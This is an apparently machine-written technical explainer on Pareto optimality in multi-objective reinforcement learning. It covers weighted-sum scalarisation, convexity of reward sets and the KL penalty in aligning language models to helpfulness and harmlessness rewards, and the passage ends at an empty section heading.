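# Pareto optimality in multi-objective reinforcement learning and the alignment of language models to several rewards

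## Pareto optimality with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains systems on two or more reward signals at once. For example, a chatbot developer wants responses that are both helpful and harmless, and a reservoir authority wants to store water for the irrigation season while keeping the lake low enough not to flood the shore. Usually no single policy, or way of behaving, earns the highest score on every signal. The concept of Pareto optimality comes from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves one score without making another worse. Many policies can be Pareto optimal, and their scores form a curve or surface of trade-offs called the Pareto frontier.

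### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

A policy is the rule a model uses to pick its output. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the same prompt can get different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards outputs that scored well.

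Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a reward model to score answers. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model, a separate neural network, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of collecting these comparisons, fitting the reward model to them, and training the language model to score well on it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant approach to aligning language models with human values. A developer with several objectives can fit one reward model for each, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

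A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained hard against it tends to drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a cost for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it was before reward training. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy in training. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts probability on responses that were unlikely under the old one. With a strength $\beta$ for this KL penalty, training maximises

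$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ holds the model close to where it started, and a small one leaves the reward in charge.

### A decision process with a vector of rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Often there is also a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, get the multi-objective version by changing one ingredient: the reward becomes a vector, with one entry for each objective. The value of a policy then becomes a vector too,

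$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \;\Big|\; \pi\Big].$$

Text generation fits this framework. Lee and colleagues take the state to be the prompt plus the tokens (words or fragments of words) written so far, and the action to be the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new token is appended to the text. Rewards are given only when the response is complete, so the sum over steps reduces to a single term. The reward vector of a language model therefore has entries $V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)]$, the average score from reward model $i$ over prompts and the policy's responses to them.

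A single reward is enough to rank any two policies, allowing for ties. If the reward is a vector, however, a policy $\pi$ may score higher than another policy $\pi'$ on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, and then the scores alone don't determine which is better.

The entries are averages, so a model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in ten and spotless answers to the rest may have the same harmlessness score as one that is slightly careless throughout. Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to show when this matters. A commuter with flexible hours can make up for late days with early ones, so only the average journey is important, but one who is fined for each late arrival needs every journey to go well. If the commuter combines the objectives by a weighted sum, the same policies are best whether the commuter judges the average or each journey, but with other rules the best policies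 can differ considerably. Comparing averages is the more common convention, and the standard definitions of dominance follow it.

### Dominance

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines dominance and Pareto optimality for $m$ objectives. Policy $\pi'$ dominates policy $\pi$ if it is at least as good on every objective, so that $V_i(\pi') \ge V_i(\pi)$ for all $i$, and better on at least one, so that $V_j(\pi') > V_j(\pi)$ for some $j$. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no available policy is strictly better on every objective. Every Pareto optimal policy is also weakly Pareto optimal, but a weakly Pareto optimal policy may not be Pareto optimal, because another policy can tie with it on some objectives and be better on the rest.

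An example from Qiu and colleagues shows how. A system chooses one of five actions, once, and collects two rewards.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Action 4 dominates every other action, so it is the only Pareto optimal choice. It dominates action 2 because the two tie at 0.8 on reward 1 and action 4 is higher on reward 2, 0.7 against 0.2. Action 2 is still weakly Pareto optimal, because no action earns more than 0.8 on reward 1, so none beats it on both rewards. Actions 1, 3 and 5 are not weakly Pareto optimal, because action 4 beats each of them on both rewards.

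Weak Pareto optimality therefore allows some actions even when another action is better on one reward and no worse on the other. Switching from action 2 to action 4, for example, raises reward 2 by 0.5 and leaves reward 1 unchanged. In practice, training can easily miss this improvement if it uses only reward 1, because the two actions tie on that reward and training may end on either.

The Pareto frontier is the set of reward vectors of all Pareto optimal policies. In the five-action example, it is the single point (0.8, 0.7). Many papers call it the Pareto front, and some, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, use the term for the policies rather than their reward vectors. Qiu and colleagues also prove that every policy that is not Pareto optimal is dominated by one that is. A person who always prefers more reward to less therefore loses nothing by considering only Pareto optimal policies.

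Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on which other policies are available. If action 4 is removed from the table, action 2 with (0.8, 0.2) and action 3 with (0.3, 0.5) both become Pareto optimal, and a problem that had an obvious answer now involves a trade-off. Similarly, a comparison of six trained models can show that none of the other five dominates a given one, which is a much weaker finding than that no possible model does. The KL penalty works against all the rewards together, so a policy trained with it may not reach the best trade-offs that the rewards alone would allow.

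### Three responses to one prompt

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness looks more like the table without action 4. Suppose a user requests something risky and there are exactly three possible responses. Response A is a full explanation, B is a guarded partial answer, and C is a polite refusal.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

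Response A scores 0.6 higher than B on helpfulness and 0.4 lower on harmlessness. B scores 0.4 higher than C on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on harmlessness. A therefore also scores higher than C on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. In every pair, each response is better on one reward, so no response dominates another. If the model must always give the same response to this prompt, it has three possible policies, and all three are Pareto optimal. This condition matters because a policy that chooses randomly between responses has its own reward vector, which must also be compared with the others.

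Pareto optimality does not favour B, even though B looks like the compromise, and it does not rule out A, which has a harmlessness score of zero. To choose one policy from the frontier, someone has to decide how much each objective counts.

### Weights

A weight vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one is the usual way to express how much each objective matters; many papers call it a preference vector. The set of all weight vectors is the simplex. For two objectives, it is a line segment from (1, 0), where only the first objective counts, to (0, 1), where only the second does. For three objectives, it is a triangle with one corner for each objective. In the interior of the simplex, every weight is positive.

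Linear scalarisation uses the weights to turn the reward vector into one number, the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i V_i(\pi).$$

With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, response A scores 0.7, B scores 0.4 and C scores 0.3, so A wins. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A scores 0.2, B scores 0.4 and C scores 0.8, so C wins. Different weights select different points on the frontier, though some Pareto optimal policies may not win under any weights.

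The weighted sum is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, so a developer can combine the reward models' scores for each response into one number and optimize it with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the developer repeats the run for each weight vector of interest, Lee and colleagues call the method multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF).

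The weight a reward is given in training, however, does not determine the outcome in any simple way. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power system whose operator wants to double the average output. Doubling the weight on output will not generally achieve this, because results can be far from proportional to the weights. They write that engineers who tune a single reward by hand try a few weightings and stop when the behaviour seems acceptable, with no way of knowing how much better an untried weighting would have been. They also object that an engineer who sets the weights is guessing at the preferences of the people who should be making the decision.

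### When somebody knows the weights

An old argument holds that multi-objective methods are unnecessary because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) reply that, to get that single reward, someone must choose the rule for combining the objectives before training starts, and standard methods must still be able to solve the resulting problem. Whether both conditions hold depends largely on when the weights become known. The survey describes three cases, which Hayes and colleagues later adopted and extended.

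When the developer knows the weights before training, the output is a single policy. If the rule for combining the rewards is a weighted sum, Roijers and colleagues accept that several objectives pose no special difficulty, because the developer can apply the weights to the rewards and solve the ordinary single-reward problem. Only nonlinear rules cause difficulty, because standard algorithms require the combined reward to add up from step to step, and under these rules it doesn't.

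In other applications, the weights become known only when the system is in use. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport network designed for short journeys and low pollution. The operator must buy credits for pollution, but their price changes every day, and replanning the whole network daily may be infeasible. It is better to compute a set of policies in advance that includes a best policy for any price, and to look up the right one each morning. Such a set, which contains a policy with the highest weighted value for every weight vector, is called a coverage set. A chatbot whose users each set their own balance between helpfulness and caution also needs a coverage set, either as a collection of models or as one model that can behave like any member of the collection.

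In other cases, nobody ever states the weights. Suppose a new railway line could make the same network faster but would spoil a beautiful view, and the committee deciding whether to build it disagrees. The algorithm still has to produce a set of policies, as it does when the price moves. The two cases differ only at the end, when people look through the set and pick a policy without putting numbers on their reasons. Roijers and colleagues argue that this suits people better than asking for weights up front, since weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives.

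The additional cases in Hayes and colleagues also call for either a single policy or a set of policies. If the system asks the user about preferences during training, it needs to produce only one policy. If preferences shift over the years, as with a government's military spending, or if users want to review a choice and revise it before acting on it, a set is the better output. A set takes more computation than a single policy, and its quality also depends on how much of the range of trade-offs it covers. The usual measure is hypervolume, the area or volume of reward space that the set dominates.

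For language models, choosing a case partly means deciding who sets the weights on the rewards. A company that ships one assistant with one fixed character is treating the weights as known, even if no one there has written them down.

### From economics to language models

Vilfredo Pareto wrote about how an economy distributes well-being among individuals, long before the mathematics of optimisation was developed. In 1951 the economist Tjalling Koopmans defined an efficient vector of commodities in his work on production. In the same year Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published their conditions for an optimum in nonlinear problems. They also considered problems with several objectives, according to the MCDM (multiple-criteria decision making) Society's *Short MCDM History*.

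Douglas J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) is the early landmark on Pareto optimality for decisions that unfold over time. It shows that a policy that varies its behaviour over time can dominate one that is Pareto optimal among policies that always take the same action in the same state. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White, there is one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that repeat a single action for ever, all three are Pareto optimal. A policy that alternates between the first two actions earns $3/(1-\gamma^2)$ on one objective and $3\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ on the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about (15.8, 14.2), while always taking the third action earns (10, 10). Alternation dominates the third action whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. With a single reward,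 varying behaviour over time gives no such advantage, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is already optimal.

White also extended the Bellman equations, the standard method for solving decision processes. They work backwards from the last step and compute the best value of each state from the best values of the states that can follow it. White replaced the single best value with the set of all undominated reward vectors. Researchers relied on this extension for four decades, until *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) showed that it can fail. The counterexample has two states, two actions and 64 policies. A full search finds six undominated vectors from the first state, but White's equations give thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which no policy attains.

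The equations can fail because they may pair one good continuation after one state with a different good continuation after another. Following that plan can require a memory of which state came up earlier, but White's policies depend only on the current state and the time. Mifrani proves that the equations hold if policies may also depend on past states, if the horizon is at most three time steps, or if the current state and action fully determine the next state. Text generation meets the last condition, so the theorem's flaw does not affect language models, for which the obstacle is the enormous number of possible texts.

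Three decades after White, Roijers and colleagues classified the field's problem types and argued against assuming that a user needs the Pareto frontier. They proposed choosing which solution set to compute based on what is known about the user's preferences and which policies are permitted. Multi-objective methods reached language models through the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues trace MORLHF to work from 2020 and 2023 that combined several rewards into one and then applied ordinary RLHF, and later methods use it as a baseline. MORLHF assumes that every weight vector is known in advance, so covering $N$ of them requires $N$ training runs and storing $N$ copies of the model.

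## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

With two objectives, every policy is a point on a plane, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one. The reward set consists of these points for all available policies. All the points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the straight line

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 = c,$$

and the weight vector, drawn as an arrow, is perpendicular to it. Raising $c$ slides the line in the direction of the arrow without turning it. To maximise the weighted sum, slide the line until it is about to leave the reward set. The policies at the last point of contact are the winners. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and the procedure is the same.

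The slope of the line is the exchange rate between the two objectives. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, one point of helpfulness counts as much as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness. The line is then steep, so its last point of contact with the reward set tends to be on the right, where the helpful policies are. With equal weights, the rate is one to one.

It is easy to show that any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, with all weights positive, is Pareto optimal. It is harder to determine whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the sum for some choice of weights, and the answer depends on which policies are available.

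### Why the winners are Pareto optimal

Suppose that every weight is positive, that policy $\pi$ has the highest weighted sum, and that some other policy $\pi'$ dominates it. The difference between their weighted sums is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi') - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\big(V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)\big).$$

No term on the right is negative, because $\pi'$ is at least as good on every objective. At least one term is positive, because $\pi'$ is better on some objective and that objective has a positive weight. Then $\pi'$ would have a higher weighted sum than the winner, which is impossible, so the winner must be Pareto optimal.

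If some weights are zero, $\pi'$ may be better only on objectives with zero weight. The two policies then have equal weighted sums, as actions 2 and 4 do in the five-action example under weights of (1, 0). A policy that is better than $\pi$ on every objective would still have a higher weighted sum, because at least one weight is positive. A policy that maximizes the weighted sum is therefore always weakly Pareto optimal, but it may not be Pareto optimal. If no other policy ties with it, it is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a weighted sum at least as high.

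This proof does not depend on the shape of the reward set. It applies to deterministic policies, random policies and the policies that a particular neural network can represent, as long as training finds the maximum.

### A guarded answer that never wins

A Pareto-optimal response may not maximize any weighted sum. In the example of the risky request, the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0) for the full explanation A, (0.4, 0.4) for the guarded partial answer B, and (0, 1) for the refusal C. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, then A scores $w$, C scores $1-w$, and B always scores 0.4. At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is 0.5 or more, so B never has the highest score, even though neither A nor C dominates it.

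But the model can choose between responses at random. If it picks A or C with equal probability, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B on both objectives. So B is Pareto optimal only if the model may not randomise. If randomising is allowed, failing to select B is not a shortcoming of the weighted sum.

Now suppose the guarded answer, B, is better written and earns (0.6, 0.6). It scores 0.6 under any weights, so it wins when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and ties with A or C at the two ends. No mixture of A and C dominates it, because the average rewards of any such mixture add to 1 and B's add to 1.2. On the plane, the improvement moves B from below the straight line between A and C, where some mixture of the two dominates it, to above the line, where equal weights make it the winner.

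### Why randomising closes the gap

The coin toss works for any two policies. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and for a language model that may use any probabilities it likes, the reward set is convex. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$. Each entry of the reward vector is

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r_i(x,y),$$

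which is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$. Take two policies and give each response a share $\alpha$ of its probability under the first and $1-\alpha$ of its probability under the second. The result is another policy, and its reward vector is $\alpha$ times the first reward vector plus $1-\alpha$ times the second. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, it covers the segment between them.

Decision processes in which the system can return to the same state need a longer argument. Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not average the values, because a change in one state alters how often the system visits the others. Qiu and colleagues work instead with the probability $\theta_h(s,a)$ that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The value of a policy is linear in these probabilities, and the only conditions on them are also linear. They must be non-negative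 and add up to one at each step, and the probability of arriving in a state must equal the probability of acting from it. Any numbers that satisfy these conditions come from a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $\theta_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\theta_h(s,a')$. With finitely many states, actions and steps, the reward set is therefore a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

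Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable rewards is convex for processes that run for ever with discounted rewards, when policies randomise at every step and depend only on the current state. According to their paper, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the reward sets of such policies were irregular, and this was the main reason they thought weighted sums could not find every Pareto optimal policy. They also note that the result follows from work on constrained decision processes dating back to 1983. A survey by Roijers and colleagues had described a related result for mixture policies, which choose one deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. In White's example with a discount factor of 0.9, choosing between the first two actions with a fair coin earns (15, 15) on average, whether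 the system tosses the coin once or at every step, so this choice dominates the third action, as alternating between the first two does.

The converse holds because the reward set is convex. The vectors that are strictly better than a weakly Pareto optimal reward vector $\mathbf{V}^0$ on every objective form a second convex set. No policy attains any of them, so the two sets don't overlap. Two convex sets that don't overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary, which is a line for two objectives and a plane for three. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the better vectors. None of its entries can be negative, because the better vectors extend without limit in every objective and a negative entry would put some of them on the wrong side. After rescaling so that its entries add up to one, $\mathbf{w}$ is a weight vector. Since $\mathbf{V}^0$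 is at the edge of the better vectors, it lies on the boundary, so no policy has a higher weighted sum under $\mathbf{w}$.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a stochastic policy is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the weighted sum for some weight vector, and Pareto optimal exactly when it does so for some strictly positive weight vector. The second result relies on the set of achievable reward vectors being a polytope, because convexity alone is not enough. Suppose the set were a quarter of a disc, containing all non-negative vectors of length at most 1. The point (1, 0) would be Pareto optimal, as no other point has a reward of 1 on the first objective, but it would maximize the weighted sum only if the second objective had zero weight. Lu, Herman and Yu prove only convexity, so they guarantee non-negative weights rather than strictly positive ones.

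The match also shortens the list of policies that a developer has to find. Roijers and colleagues observe that a developer needs every Pareto optimal policy only when the policies must be deterministic and the rule for combining objectives may be nonlinear. In every other case, a set of deterministic policies that includes a best policy for each weight vector is enough, because mixtures of them make up the rest of the frontier. The mixtures must be between neighbouring policies, though. With the improved guarded answer, the frontier runs from A to B to C, and an equal mixture of A and C gives only (0.5, 0.5), which B dominates.

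### When randomising is not acceptable

For deterministic policies, Qiu and colleagues prove that any policy maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, but they show by counterexample that some Pareto optimal policies maximize no weighted sum. The counterexample has four actions, with rewards (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). The first, second and fourth are Pareto optimal. With weight $w$ on the first reward and $1 - w$ on the second, the first action scores $w$, the second 0.5 and the fourth $0.3 + 0.35w$. The second action scores highest when $w$ is below 0.5, and the first when $w$ is above 0.5. At 0.5 they tie at 0.5, while the fourth scores 0.475, so the fourth action never scores highest. A stochastic policy that chooses the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7 has expected rewards (0.65, 0.35), which dominate the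 fourth action's, but deterministic policies can't mix actions this way.

There are good reasons to forbid randomising. Roijers and colleagues give the example of clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds that a random policy can be hard to explain to practitioners because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. The coin toss between A and C has a similar drawback. Half the people who make the risky request get the full explanation, and the average harmlessness of 0.5 doesn't make those responses safer. A developer who cares about every response, like the commuter who is fined for each late arrival, could reasonably prefer the guarded answer with (0.4, 0.4).

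Such a developer is not maximising a weighted sum of averages. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even though it never has the highest weighted sum. This preference is sensible, but it implies a nonlinear rule for combining the objectives.

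A language model usually samples its tokens, so it is a stochastic policy. It becomes deterministic if it always takes the most probable next token. Even then, its average rewards depend on many prompts, and it can answer some and refuse others. Suppose that answering a prompt in full, rather than refusing, gains $g$ points of helpfulness and costs $d$ points of harmlessness. The full answer has the higher weighted sum when $wg > (1-w)d$, that is, when

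$$w > \frac{d}{g+d}.$$

A mild question with $g=0.8$ and $d=0.2$ gets a full answer once $w$ passes 0.2, while a dangerous one with $g=0.5$ and $d=1$ gets one only above 0.67. As the developer raises $w$, prompts switch from refusal to full answer in order of harm per point of helpfulness, starting with the lowest. The average rewards therefore pass through many intermediate values without any randomness. A guarded answer is still never chosen if it lies below the line between the refusal and the full answer for the same prompt.

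### Flat faces

Even when every Pareto optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum under some weights, it may tie with many others. Under equal weights, every mixture of A (always answering) and C (always refusing) scores exactly 0.5. With the original B, these mixtures make up the whole frontier. If the weight on helpfulness is slightly above 0.5, A alone has the highest score, and if it is slightly below, C does. Equal weights reach every point on the frontier in the sense of the theorem, but they can't be used to select a particular one.

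Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They call the weighted sum less controllable here because a developer would have to find all the tied policies and then choose among them. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable values and can pick out individual points on a flat face.

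Lu, Herman and Yu give an example that shows how few weights make stochastic policies optimal. It has two states and two actions, the chance of staying in the current state is always one half, and the discount factor is 0.5. One action gives rewards of (1, 5) in the first state and (10, 1) in the second, and the other gives (5, 1) and (5, 2). Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have values of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). The first three are the corners of the frontier, and (10, 2.5) lies below it. The policy with value (4, 8.5) is optimal when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) is optimal between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) is optimal above 1/2. The frontier between the corners consists of stochastic policies, which are optimal only when that weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2.

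No one picking weights will hit such a value by accident, and Lu, Herman and Yu argue that even someone who knew it could not use it reliably. A tiny numerical error moves the result to a corner, and with no error the algorithm returns an arbitrary policy from the face. They also note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which excludes almost the entire frontier in problems like this one. Training with many different weights can therefore produce the same few policies, even though the theorem about coverage is correct.

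### What the KL penalty changes

Lu, Herman and Yu's remedy is to add the same strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. If two different policies tie under such a function, a blend of them scores higher than either, so only one policy can be optimal. Their learning algorithm, CAPQL, uses this idea. They report that its results on simulated robot tasks varied little between random seeds, while other methods based on weighted sums were less stable.

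The KL penalty in language model training does the same job. For one prompt, write $R(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ for the weighted reward of response $y$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

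where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $R(y)$ turns the training objective into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. It gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its weighted reward divided by $\beta$.

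With equal weights, A and C have the same weighted reward, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. A model that refused twice as often as it answered in full before training will still do so afterwards.

Suppose B is at (0.4, 0.4), the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula then gives the following results.

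| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The penalty replaces the sudden jump at equal weights with a gradual but very uneven change. As the weight rises in steps of 0.1, helpfulness increases by about a third of a point, then about an eighth, then only about 0.03. The ratio of the probability of A to that of C is $\exp\big((2w-1)/\beta\big)$ here, so each step multiplies it by about 7.4. This adds a lot of helpfulness when the two responses are equally likely, but hardly any when A already has a probability of 0.94.

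Indraneel Das and John Dennis examined this drawback of weighted sums in 1997. It applies to any curved frontier, with or without a KL penalty, because the weights determine the frontier's slope at the point that maximizes the sum. A small change in the weights therefore moves that point a long way where the frontier is nearly straight, and hardly at all where it bends sharply. A developer who trains five models at evenly spaced weights may get four that behave almost identically and a fifth that behaves very differently.

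The strength of the penalty determines how severe the problem is. Suppose the developer wants full answers to be three times as likely as refusals. The weight on helpfulness has to be about 0.555 with $\beta = 0.1$, and about 0.5055 with $\beta = 0.01$. In the second case, a weight of 0.51 already makes the ratio more than seven to one. A stronger penalty spaces the trade-offs more evenly but narrows their range. With $\beta = 1$, weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on helpfulness give about (0.47, 0.47), (0.50, 0.43) and (0.54, 0.40), and putting all the weight on helpfulness raises it only to 0.64.

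### Pareto optimal in which sense?

None of the policies in the table is Pareto optimal on the two rewards alone, because each gives B some probability, and moving that probability to a suitable mixture of A and C would raise both rewards. For example, the first policy earns about (0.48, 0.48), while choosing A or C with equal probability earns (0.5, 0.5).

The coin toss is farther from the reference policy, with a divergence of about 0.41, compared with about 0.08 for the first policy in the table. If the developer counts closeness to the reference as a third objective, with value $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the coin toss no longer dominates the trained policy, because it is worse on that objective, though better on the other two.

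The same holds in general. The training objective is a weighted sum of the rewards and closeness, with weight $\beta$ on closeness. Dividing it by $1+\beta$ makes the weights sum to one without changing which policy maximizes it. If all the weights are positive, the earlier proof applies, so $\pi^*$ is Pareto optimal for the rewards and closeness together. This is still true if a reward has zero weight, because $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, and a unique maximizer is always Pareto optimal.

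Varying the reward weights at a fixed penalty coefficient $\beta$ reaches only part of the frontier, and covering the rest requires varying $\beta$ as well. When two models are compared, the one that stayed much closer to the reference policy may have lower rewards because of the penalty rather than because of worse training.

### The dispute over non-convex frontiers

Papers on language models often state as a known fact that weighted sums cannot reach the whole frontier. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They support this with the geometry of the sliding line, which can touch a frontier only where it bulges outwards. They consider the limitation especially serious for language models, because sampling text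 makes the objectives highly nonlinear and non-convex in the model's parameters. Their method therefore changes the weights during training.

The geometric argument is correct, but it applies to language models only if their frontiers bend inwards. The frontier over all stochastic policies does not, because the set of rewards those policies can achieve is convex. The survey by Roijers and colleagues, which Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for the claim, finds that a weighted sum misses points on the frontier only when policies must be deterministic. For stochastic policies, the survey proves that mixtures of policies that are each optimal for some weighting cover the whole frontier.

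The shape of the frontier depends only on which reward vectors the model can produce, so a complicated relation between parameters and rewards does not by itself make the frontier bend inwards. For example, a model with a single parameter $\theta$ might give response A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and response C otherwise, with rewards $(p, 1-p)$. Both rewards are non-convex functions of $\theta$, but the frontier is the straight segment from A to C.

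A stronger version of the argument concerns the size of the network. One network of fixed size can't represent every distribution over texts, and the average of two distributions that it can represent may be one that it can't. Suppose a response has two tokens, each of them "yes" or "no". Two yeses make a full answer worth (1, 0), two noes make a refusal worth (0, 1), and anything else is nonsense worth (0, 0). A very simple model chooses each token independently, with the same probability $p$ of "yes", and earns

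$$\big(p^2,\ (1-p)^2\big).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the two objectives are (0.25, 0.25), well below the (0.5, 0.5) of a coin toss between the full answer and the refusal. Yet every value of $p$ is Pareto optimal among the policies this model can represent, because increasing $p$ always raises one objective and lowers the other. For this model the frontier does bend inwards, so the weighted sum $wp^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$ is highest at one of the frontier's two ends, $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, whatever the weights are.

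A slightly better model fixes the problem by conditioning its second token on its first. It can output "yes" first with probability $p$ and then repeat its first token, which earns $(p, 1-p)$. Language models condition each token on the ones before it, so they can commit to a random choice in this way. A large network's frontier is probably close to the convex one, though not necessarily identical, and the gap has to be measured. A developer who suspects a gap can keep two trained models and choose between them at random for each prompt. Varying the probability of choosing each model attains every expected reward vector on the segment between theirs, but requires storing both models.

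Training may also fail to find the best policy that the network can represent. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes each objective as a function $J_i(\theta)$ of the policy's parameters, and such functions are typically non-convex. A method that improves the policy in small steps can then stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a better policy exists further away. In the two-token model with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the weighted sum is highest at $p = 1$, where it equals 0.6. But below $p = 0.4$ the sum rises as $p$ falls, so training that starts at $p = 0.3$ moves to $p = 0$, where the model always refuses and the sum is only 0.4.

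The weighted sum ranks the policies correctly here, so this failure comes from the search. Training on a single reward has the same problem, because there too a neural network's reward is a non-convex function of its parameters. The failure could well justify changing the weights during training, since a different weighting might move the model past $p = 0.4$.

Lu, Wang and colleagues compare their method with runs at three fixed weightings. The method could do better than these runs because the frontier bends inwards, because training is more effective, or because the method finds trade-offs between the three weightings. To show that weighted sums miss part of the frontier, a researcher would need a policy that the same network can represent and that no other such policy dominates, along with evidence that it does not maximise the weighted sum under any fixed weights.

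## Why the whole frontier is hard to find

If a language model may randomise, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards for some weights. A developer still has to find those weights and train the policies, and the proof gives no upper bound on how much work that takes.

### Counting policies and corners

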